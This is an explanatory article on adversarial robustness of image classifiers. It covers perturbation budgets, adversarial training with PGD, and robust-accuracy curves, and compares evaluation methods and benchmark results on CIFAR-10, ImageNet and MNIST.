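# Why adversarially trained classifiers lose accuracy as perturbations grow, and how detection compares

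## What does it mean for a classifier to withstand a perturbation of a given size?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would alter the label of an image their networks had classified correctly, and found a hard-to-see change that did so for every image they tried.

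The most established defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images instead of the originals. It helps, but the network's accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. Other defences try to detect altered images and refuse to label them. Comparing the two approaches requires a way to measure the size of a change and a definition of what it means to withstand one.

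### The size of a change

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes on which researchers run most of these experiments, have 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, added to the first. Two measures of its size are common:

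- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. Each value in an image is usually stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm therefore lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each in its own direction.

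Such small shifts are dangerous because they can change every input at once, each in its own direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a weighted sum, the basic operation of a neural network. If n inputs have weights of average magnitude m, and every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so at ε = 8/255 the sum grows by about 96m, as much as if 96 inputs of average weight had each moved across their whole range.

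The same ε allows very different changes in the two norms. A change that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move one value across half its range, or all of them by about 2.3/255. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the general relation, which is that the ℓ2 length of a change to d numbers is at least its ℓ∞ size and at most √d times that size. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore make every change that an ℓ2 attacker with the same ε can, and usually many more.

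Most published results use a handful of budgets. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard of the same name. It uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They describe these budgets as small enough that the true label should stay the same. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, traced the customary values 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to the 8-bit storage format. They knew of no published reason for the exact choices, so the budgets are best read as conventions.

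### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and rejection

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share that it labels correctly under every change of size ε or less, so an image counts as an error if even one such change causes a misclassification. Robust accuracy can be far below clean accuracy. Risse and colleagues attacked a small network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and found a robust accuracy of 40% at ε = 1/255 and 1% at ε = 4/255.

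Some classifiers can also refuse to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model as a predictor combined with a rejector. The model returns the predictor's label if the rejector accepts it and a rejection symbol otherwise. The idea dates to Chow's work in 1970, long before adversarial examples, and was first meant to hand doubtful cases to a person. Rejecting an altered image counts as a success against an attacker, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) treats rejecting an unaltered image as an error.

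### The objective of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's output for image x gets further from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by inserting an attacker into this average:

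**minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

In the inner maximum, the attacker takes the weights as fixed and finds the change within the budget that does the most damage on a given image. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the weights for which this damage, averaged over images, is smallest. The budget appears only in the inner problem, as the limit on δ.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. PGD works as follows for the ℓ∞ norm.

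1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each value of the image a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 values, this tells the attacker whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
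4. Project back into the permitted region: any value that has moved more than ε from the original returns to the limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 returns to the nearer end.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In symbols, one round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection in step 4. The step uses the gradient's sign because, if the loss were linear in the image, the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget would move each value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had used that single full-sized step as their attack. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can adjust when the loss is not linear.

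For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, in units of 1/255. Suppose a pixel's original red value is 120 and the attack starts it at 123. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, the maximum allowed, where it stays. Training alters every image in a batch this way, then updates the weights on the altered images as usual. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for improving the outer objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the training loss on altered images still fell steadily in the experiments.

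The network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on clean images.

PGD is also used to test trained networks, but a failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists, so attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which adds self-adjusting step sizes, a second loss function, a search for the smallest harmful change and an attack that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. AutoAttack remains the accepted standard; *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, relies on its results for 98 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The top-ranked network on RobustBench, which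 Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

### Where the min-max form comes from

Preparing for the worst case is a much older idea than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace the formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Researchers in robust optimisation took it up in earnest in the late 1990s, with work by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and by El Ghaoui and colleagues. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, illustrate it with an investor who does not know next month's returns. The investor writes down a set of returns to guard against, called the uncertainty set, and picks the portfolio with the highest expected return among those that lose no money for any returns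 in the set. The guarantee does not depend on probabilities, and it holds only for returns inside the set.

Before adversarial training existed, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that the regularised support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, solves a robust optimisation problem. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, then derived adversarial training of neural networks from robust optimisation. Their uncertainty set is a ball of chosen radius ε around each training image, containing every image within that distance of it.

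Bertsimas and colleagues remark that a larger uncertainty set generally lowers an investor's expected return, because the portfolio has to satisfy more cases. Similarly, a classifier's robust accuracy tends to fall as the set of allowed perturbations grows, and it can never rise.

### Why robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget

A(f, ε) denotes the robust accuracy of classifier f at budget ε, and ε₁ < ε₂ are two budgets.

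If ε₁ ≤ ε₂, the ball of radius ε₂ around an image contains the ball of radius ε₁. A fixed classifier f that is correct everywhere in the larger ball is therefore correct everywhere in the smaller one. The images that survive at ε₂ are a subset of those that survive at ε₁, so A(f, ε₂) ≤ A(f, ε₁).

The best achievable robust accuracy also cannot rise as the budget grows, even if we build a new classifier for each budget. Let A*(ε) be the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can reach at ε, or the least upper bound if none reaches it. For any classifier f, including one designed for ε₂, the first result gives A(f, ε₂) ≤ A(f, ε₁), and by definition A(f, ε₁) ≤ A*(ε₁). So no classifier can do better at ε₂ than A*(ε₁), which means that A*(ε₂) ≤ A*(ε₁).

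The second argument also holds if "any classifier" means any network of a given design. But we can't use it to rank the networks from two training runs, since either may be far from the best. Measured figures can also occasionally break the first rule, when an attack finds an error at a small budget but misses it at a large one.

The two ends of the best possible curve are easier to determine than the middle. At ε = 0, robust accuracy is clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right under attack for at most one image in ten, which is no better than giving every picture the same label. Any classifier with clean accuracy above 10% must therefore lose accuracy as ε grows.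 How fast accuracy falls between these ends, and why, remains open.

### The accuracy curve as a count of distances

The accuracy curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. A test image's distance to the nearest error is its distance, in the chosen norm, to the nearest image that the classifier labels as something other than the test image's true class. This distance is 0 if the classifier already gets the test image wrong. A budget of ε is enough to reach an error exactly when the distance is ε or less, so robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images whose distance exceeds ε. Risse and colleagues define their curve as the share whose distance is ε or less, which is one minus robust accuracy.

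Take ten test images at distances of 0, 2, 5, 7, 9, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 30, in units of 1/255.

| Budget (in 1/255) | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 4 | 8 | 80% |
| 8 | 6 | 60% |
| 9 | 4 | 40% |
| 16 | 2 | 20% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% |

Clean accuracy is 90%, because one image is misclassified even without a perturbation. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 lowers accuracy from 60% to 20%. Half of that loss comes between 8 and 9, because two images have their nearest errors at the same distance. An accuracy curve is steep where many images have their nearest errors at about the same distance, and flat where few do.

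We can learn little about this from the average distance, which is 10.9 in the example. A second classifier with nine of the images at distance 11 and one at 10 would have the same average, but its robust accuracy would be 100% at 8/255 and zero at 16/255. It would easily beat the first classifier at 8/255, the customary budget, and lose to it at 16/255. A leaderboard with ε fixed at 8/255 would show only the first of these results.

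The ranking of real networks can also change with perturbation size. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks, including one with adversarial training and one trained with a different robust loss. At 1/255, the adversarially trained network had 62% robust accuracy and the other had 57%. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 8% and the other had 27%.

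## How is accuracy measured across perturbation sizes?

An accuracy curve shows, for each perturbation size, the fraction of images whose nearest error is farther away than that size. Nobody can compute the exact distance to the nearest error for a large network, so researchers estimate it with attacks. If an attack finds a harmful change of size 7/255, the true distance is 7/255 or less, so a measured curve always lies on or above the true one. A high curve may mean that the classifier is robust, or only that the attack is weak.

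### Two ways to draw the curve

The direct method is to run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at several perturbation budgets and plot the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly at each one. Because the runs are independent, the attack may cause an image to be misclassified at 4/255 but fail to do so at 8/255.

Searching for the smallest successful budget on each image avoids both problems. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with ten search steps, which works as follows for the ℓ∞ norm.

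1. Run the attack at ε = 1/255.
2. If it fails, double ε; if it succeeds, halve it. Continue until there is one budget at which the attack fails and a larger one at which it succeeds.
3. Spend the remaining search steps on repeatedly testing the midpoint between the two.

If the attack fails at perturbation sizes 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8, in units of 1/255, the search has used four steps. The remaining six each halve the interval between 4 and 8, leaving it 1/16 of a unit wide.

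The other method is a minimum-distance attack, which searches for the smallest harmful change from the start. It cannot simply follow a gradient, because "the label is wrong" is a yes-or-no condition with no slope. One solution is to adjust the perturbation budget during the attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) adapted APGD, the successor to PGD, in this way. Their attack estimates a starting budget from the gradient, shrinks it whenever it finds an error, expands it otherwise, and records the smallest harmful change. Each image needs one run, which yields one distance. The tester sorts these distances to plot the whole accuracy curve, which can never rise as perturbations grow.

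The compute an attack uses is usually counted in queries. A query is one pass through the network, either forward to compute the output or backward to compute a gradient, so a PGD step takes two. Running PGD for 100 steps at each of 20 perturbation sizes takes 4,000 queries per image, and a finer grid takes more. A minimum-distance attack with 1,000 steps takes 2,000 queries per image and gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

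The difference is larger for AutoAttack, which stops work on an image once one of its four attacks succeeds. Figures recorded by Scionis and colleagues imply that it makes nearly 10,000 queries for each image that survives all four. A ten-point curve with an average robust accuracy of 50% would then take about 50,000 queries per image. Their own combinations of minimum-distance attacks produced complete curves with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. At the customary perturbation budgets in the ℓ∞ norm, the 12,000-query version was a slightly weaker test than AutoAttack, giving robust accuracies 0.2 points higher on average across 13 networks not used in its design. In the ℓ2 norm it was the stronger test, with robust accuracies 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's.

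### Why the curve must reach zero

Most early defences against adversarial examples failed soon after publication, when other researchers attacked them more carefully. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues responded with *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. They recommend plotting accuracy against perturbation size, and increasing the size until accuracy reaches zero.

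Some accuracy results are impossible at large perturbation budgets. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so accuracy cannot beat guessing. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any picture with any other, including one that the classifier labels differently, so accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives every picture the same label.

Suppose a tester reports robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 62% at 8/255, 45% at 16/255, 41% at 32/255, and 40% at both 64/255 and 128/255. The true accuracy at 128/255 cannot exceed 10%, so the attack missed errors on at least 30% of the images. Errors are rarer and harder to find at 8/255 than at 128/255, so there is little reason to trust the 62% either.

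Gradient masking is a common reason for measured accuracy to level off as the perturbation budget grows. The defence leaves the network with gradients that are close to zero or point in useless directions, so PGD fails to find harmful changes that exist within the larger budget. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise also trying attacks that use no gradients. These should do worse than gradient attacks, so if they succeed on images where PGD fails, the gradients are probably misleading.

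Faulty software can have the same effect. When Cinà and colleagues ran published attack programs with no limit on perturbation size, one library's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images in the ℓ∞ norm, while other attacks succeeded on 100% against the same networks. A curve based on the faulty program would level off at about 57% accuracy.

A flat stretch in the middle of a curve is no cause for alarm if the curve later falls, since there may simply be few images with errors at those distances. Other warning signs in the 2019 guide are:

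- accuracy that rises as the budget grows;
- a one-step attack that beats an iterated one;
- a typical distance larger than the data allow. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is below 9, so no classifier can have a median distance above that.

An attack can pass these checks and still be weak, because it may find every error at 128/255 but miss most of those at 8/255.

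### Perturbation size and attack effort

Attack effort is how thoroughly the tester searches for a change within the perturbation budget that causes a misclassification. It depends on the number of steps, the number of random restarts and the choice of attacks. Measured accuracy depends on both the budget and the attack effort, and more effort lowers it towards the true robust accuracy, which depends only on the budget.

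The 2019 guide suggests doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack breaks more images, which would mean it had not converged. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although attacks on some defences have needed a million. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so limiting the number of steps is rarely a realistic way to model a weaker attacker.

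Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much the number of attack steps can affect the result. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 42 pretrained vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features, using 100 ImageNet classes and leaving the encoders unchanged. Then they attacked 994 test images with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, first with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200. Both attacks used five restarts at each of two step sizes.

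Their measure, survival, is more generous than robust accuracy. It leaves out images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and it counts an image as lost only if the correct class falls below the class that ranked second on the clean image.

With the perturbation radius held fixed, increasing the attack from 10 to 200 steps cut the survival of ViT-B/16, an image transformer trained with labels, from 60.1% to 8.4%, a drop of 51.7 points. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 points. Even 200 steps missed some successful attacks on ViT-B/16, since its survival fell to 5.9% with 500. The extra steps raised the recorded attack time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

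The 10-step result did not predict which encoders would collapse. The Spearman correlation between survival at 10 steps and the later loss was −0.006. This measure compares two rankings, and is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

### Drift as an early warning

Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in the records of the same short attack. It uses the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the rival. An attack succeeds by pushing the margin to zero or below. Three quantities describe how far the margin falls:

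- L is the fall that the gradient at the clean image predicts for a change of size ε, as if the margin were a straight slope.
- D₁ is the actual fall after one full-sized step in the gradient's direction.
- D₁₀ is the largest fall found by 10-step PGD or by that single step.

Drift is the extra fall from iterating, in units of the predicted fall:

**ρ₁₀ = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L**

For example, an image might have a margin of 3.0 and a predicted fall in margin of 2.0. If a one-step attack lowers the margin by 1.2 and a ten-step attack lowers it by 2.0, drift is (2.0 − 1.2) / 2.0 = 0.4. The image is still classified correctly, with a margin of 1.0. If a 200-step attack lowers the margin by 3.4, drift is (3.4 − 1.2) / 2.0 = 1.1, and the image is misclassified because the fall exceeds its original margin.

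If the loss were linear, one step would do all the damage and drift would be zero. High drift means that PGD added a lot of damage by changing direction, and an attack that is still adding damage this way after ten steps will probably add more with 200. In perturbations saved from six encoders, drift had a correlation of 0.982 with the damage from moving away from the initial direction, which is consistent with this explanation.

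The median drift of an encoder's images had a correlation of +0.811 with its later loss. Median drift was 0.68 for ViT-B/16 and 0.16 for DINO ViT-S/16. The exact strength of the relationship is uncertain because many of the encoders are closely related. Resampling whole families of encoders gave a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.95. Drift is most useful for choosing which encoders to re-examine. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. A tester with time to re-examine only 11 encoders would catch 11 of those 17 by choosing the ones with the highest drift, but 5 by choosing the ones with the highest survival.

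The experiments at other radii separate the effect of perturbation size from the effect of the number of attack steps. In the ℓ∞ norm, the researchers attacked all 42 encoders at five budgets, with both 10 and 100 steps.

| ℓ∞ budget (in 1/255) | Median survival, 10 steps | Median survival, 100 steps | Correlation of drift with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 56.1% | +0.84 |
| 0.375 | 48.7% | 33.9% | +0.82 |
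| 0.5 | 33.4% | 17.8% | +0.70 |
| 0.75 | 15.1% | 4.7% | +0.45 |
| 1.0 | 6.2% | 1.3% | +0.39 |

Reading down a column shows the effect of perturbation size, and reading across a row shows the effect of more attack steps. The extra steps matter more at larger budgets, cutting median survival by about a sixth at the smallest budget and by almost four fifths at the largest. Images that survive a short attack are therefore least likely to survive a longer one when the budget is large. Drift predicts losses less well at larger budgets, mainly because so few images are left to lose.

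In a separate test with ℓ2 radii from 0.10 to 0.40, drift at a smaller radius also helped predict which encoders would lose most of their surviving images at a larger one. The correlation averaged 0.615 over ten pairs of radii and was at least 0.5 in nine. The prediction failed between 0.30 and 0.40, where most encoders had already collapsed.

These encoders had no adversarial training, which is why perturbation budgets below 1/255 were enough to break them. In the same study, increasing the attack from 10 to 200 steps at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 did not lower the accuracy of four adversarially trained encoders. This suggests that 10 steps are enough to test such networks at small radii, but it doesn't show how many are needed near the radii where their accuracy falls.

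### How AttackBench scores the attacks

The height of the accuracy curve depends on the attack, so it helps to know which attacks are effective. The usual scores, success rate at one perturbation budget and median distance, each describe a single point on the curve. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to compare attacks over the whole range of perturbation sizes. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, allowing each at most 2,000 queries per image.

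For each image they kept the smallest distance that any attack had found. These distances form the best known curve for that network, and an attack scores well if its own curve lies close to it:

**optimality = (A₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ε₀ − area under the best curve)**

Here A₀ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and both areas are measured up to ε₀. A₀ε₀ is the area under the curve if the attack never succeeded. With A₀ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 20, this is 18. If the best curve has an area of 8 and the attack's curve has an area of 10, optimality is (18 − 10) / (18 − 8), or 80%. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%.

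Measuring optimality reveals weaknesses in an attack that an unlimited budget hides. The one-step attack caused errors on 97.6% of CIFAR-10 images when it could make ℓ∞ changes of any size, so its curve would almost pass the zero-accuracy check. But its optimality was only 62.9%, because it made much larger changes than necessary to cause those errors.

Measured accuracy depends on an attack's implementation as well as its algorithm. With ℓ1 budgets, which limit the total size of the changes, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in a widely used library. The library version made five random starts by default instead of one, and used up its queries before it could explore smaller budgets. A tester who relied on it would have drawn a much higher accuracy curve for the same network.

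AttackBench also compares the two ways of drawing a curve more fairly. With equal queries in the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, APGD combined with the budget search scored 97.5%, while PDPGD, the best minimum-distance attack, scored 90.8%. Searching with a good fixed-budget attack was therefore more accurate, though it took about two and a half times as long to run.

No attack scored 100%, so combining several gives a lower and more accurate curve. The best known curve is still only an estimate. If a defence weakens every attack in the collection in the same way, the curve will be too high even though all the attacks can score well.

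### When two curves cross

The small networks that Risse and colleagues tested changed places between 1/255 and 8/255. An invented example shows how this can happen even with perfect attacks. Take five test images and two classifiers, A and B, with these distances to the nearest error, in units of 1/255:

- A: 6, 9, 10, 11 and 12
- B: 2, 3, 9, 20 and 26

| Budget (in 1/255) | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
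|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 60% |
| 8 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 12 | 0% | 40% |
| 16 | 0% | 40% |
| 26 | 0% | 0% |

At the usual perturbation size of 8/255, classifier A's accuracy is 20 points higher than classifier B's. At 12/255, A's accuracy is 0% and B's is 40%. A is about equally robust on every image, while B is very robust on two images and barely robust on two others.

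The ranking of published defences also depends on perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues plotted accuracy against perturbation size for 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks. In the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, they compared a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations with one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. The ℓ∞ network was more accurate at the customary budget of 0.5 (70.3% versus 58.9%) but less accurate at larger budgets. Changing the budget moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. Reversals beyond the customary budget were much rarer in the ℓ∞ norm, where the researchers observed only one, between two ImageNet networks.

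### What a single number leaves out

The median distance is the budget at which half the images are misclassified. It is 10 for classifier A and 9 for B, so A looks slightly better. The median is easy to understand and a few extreme images do not affect it, but for the same reason it would stay at 9 if B's two best images had distances of 10 instead of 20 and 26. It can also hide a failed attack, because it stays finite even if the attack finds no error on 40% of the images.

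The area under the accuracy curve uses every distance. An image at distance d adds its share to the curve's height only from 0 to d, so the area under the complete curve equals the average distance. This is 9.6 for A and 12 for B, so B looks better by this measure. The two summaries rank A and B differently because the average counts the full distances of B's two very robust images.

Area often still depends on a chosen budget, which is the largest perturbation the tester counts. If the curves stop at 16/255, B's two largest distances each count as 16, its area drops to 9.2, and A wins again. Area also depends on clean accuracy, because every image the classifier gets wrong without an attack has a distance of zero. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues therefore warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* against using it to compare networks with different clean accuracies. Someone choosing a classifier to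 use may want clean errors to count against it, but someone studying robustness alone will not.

Scionis and colleagues still rank defences by area, using the same stopping point for every network in a comparison. They divide each network's area by that of an imaginary network that has, for each image, the largest distance achieved by any network in the group. A network's score therefore depends on which others are in the group. Scionis and colleagues also caution that area is an average over the whole range, and advise choosing between defences according to which perturbation sizes matter for the intended use. For example, their two CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy curves cross score 59.5% and 60.4%, but their accuracies differ by more than 11 points at a budget of 0.5.

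## What do benchmark sweeps show?

A sweep attacks one fixed network with larger and larger perturbations. In published sweeps, adversarially trained networks keep the most accuracy under attack, but they still lose much of it before the perturbation reaches twice the size used in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls steadily from small perturbations upwards, while on MNIST it barely falls until the perturbation exceeds the training size, then collapses just beyond it.

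### Sixteen defences in 2020

In 2020, Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, tested eight CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks against 15 attacks. They chose models with public code and trained weights, and deliberately included some defences that other researchers had already broken. The attacks differ in how much the attacker knows:

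- five need full access to the network, including its gradients;
- four build the perturbation on a substitute network and then apply it to the target;
- four use only the target's output probabilities;
- two use only its final label.

Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against perturbation size, searching over budgets for the attacks that use a fixed budget. They also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries, with the ℓ∞ budget held at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for ImageNet. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images.

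The table below gives three points on each CIFAR-10 curve in the ℓ∞ norm: clean accuracy, the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, and accuracy at 8/255. Dong and colleagues used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, and ran it for 20 steps, each 15% of the budget.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Budget for 50% accuracy (in 1/255) | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
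| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.9% | 9.4 | 56.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 7.7 | 48.3% |
| Certified training at 2/255 | 66.3% | 4.1 | 34.3% |
| Random noise inside the network | 86.1% | 4.6 | 23.5% |
| Three networks trained to differ | 94.1% | 2.0 | 12.2% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 80.9% | 2.0 | 3.2% |
| DeepDefense, a penalty during training | 79.7% | 0.3 | 0.0% |
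| No defence | 92.6% | 0.5 | 0.0% |

The two adversarially trained networks are clearly the most robust, and both were trained with a budget of about 8/255. TRADES differs from the standard method in its loss, which favors correct labels on clean images and similar outputs on clean and altered ones. At larger budgets, iterative attacks reduced the accuracy of all eight networks to zero. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. For example, both adversarially trained networks are large residual networks, while the DeepDefense network has only five layers.

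The ranking changes several times as the budget grows. The ensemble of three networks falls from first in clean accuracy to fifth at 8/255, while the network with certified training rises from last to third. The certified network overtakes the network with random noise between about 4.6/255, where the noisy network still has 50% accuracy, and 8/255, where the noisy network trails by 11 points.

Whether standard adversarial training or TRADES gives higher accuracy changes at least twice as perturbations grow. Standard adversarial training is 2.4 points better on clean images, but TRADES is 8.5 points better at 8/255. TRADES is still ahead at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), but standard adversarial training leads again at 0.15 (about 38/255). This last reversal probably matters little in practice, because few images are still classified correctly under such large perturbations, and a 20-step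 attack may miss errors on some that appear to be.

### How the attacker's knowledge changes the curve

The same defence can have very different accuracy curves under different attacks. With the one-step attack, the ensemble of three networks scored 56.0% at 8/255, the same as standard adversarial training. It scored 12.2% with BIM and 2.4% with NATTACK, which uses only output probabilities. This pattern is a sign of gradient masking. NATTACK was also stronger than BIM against the network with JPEG compression, which scored zero rather than 3.2%. For the two adversarially trained networks, accuracy under BIM and NATTACK differed by no more than a point.

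Random noise had the opposite effect. The network with internal noise scored 79.7% against NES, another attack that uses only output probabilities, but 23.5% against BIM. NES estimates the gradient by comparing the network's outputs on slightly different images, and the noise makes those comparisons unreliable. For BIM, Dong and colleagues averaged over the noise. A sweep with NES alone would have made this defence look far better than adversarial training, which scored 65.5% against NES.

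The least informative results come from perturbations built on a substitute network. At 8/255, the undefended network had 70.3% accuracy against BIM perturbations built this way and 0.0% against BIM with full access to the network. Dong and colleagues used the TRADES network as the substitute for every target except TRADES itself. Croce and colleagues later found that perturbations built on a robust network transfer poorly to networks that are not robust, which probably explains the 70.3%. That result reflects how unsuitable the substitute was and is weak evidence of the undefended network's resistance to attack.

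On ImageNet, the most robust network against attackers with full access to the model was again adversarially trained, and had extra layers to remove noise from its internal features. It was trained on perturbations of up to 16/255, and its clean accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 78.0% for an undefended network. Two defences that use randomness did better than the others in most tests where the attacker could only query the network, as the noisy network had on CIFAR-10.

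Croce and colleagues criticised the benchmark for leaving out some of the best defences and attacks of the time, and for sometimes reporting more robustness than the original papers had. The second problem seems to affect standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues measured 48.3% accuracy at 8/255, while Mądry and colleagues had measured 45.8% with 20 steps of PGD on a network with the same clean accuracy. The broad ranking at 8/255 is more reliable than the exact accuracies on the curves.

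### A slope on CIFAR-10 and a cliff on MNIST

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) tested networks trained with standard adversarial training on perturbations much larger than those used in training. They used a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network for MNIST, and attacked both with 200-step PGD in the ℓ∞ norm.

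| Dataset | Training budget | Test budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 98% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 91% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.4 | 15% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses 34 points of accuracy between 0 and 8/255, its training budget, and another 35 between 8/255 and 16/255. Its accuracy therefore falls by a little over four points for each extra 1/255, both within the budget and beyond it. The fall is steeper beyond the budget only as a share of the remaining accuracy, because the first 8/255 removes about two fifths of the correct answers and the next 8/255 removes two thirds of the rest.

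On MNIST, the network loses 7 points of accuracy as the perturbation grows from 0 to the training budget of 0.3, and another 76 points between 0.3 and 0.4. Per unit of perturbation, accuracy falls more than 30 times as fast beyond the training budget as within it. Increasing the perturbation by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4, lowers accuracy by more than twice as many points as doubling it does on CIFAR-10.

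The distance at which the attack first succeeds varies more across images on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 13% of images are misclassified without an attack. The attack first succeeds within 8/255 for another 34%, between 8/255 and 16/255 for 35%, and between 16/255 and 32/255 for 17%. On MNIST, it first succeeds between 0.3 and 0.4 for 76% of images, so training pushed most errors just past the budget it guarded against.

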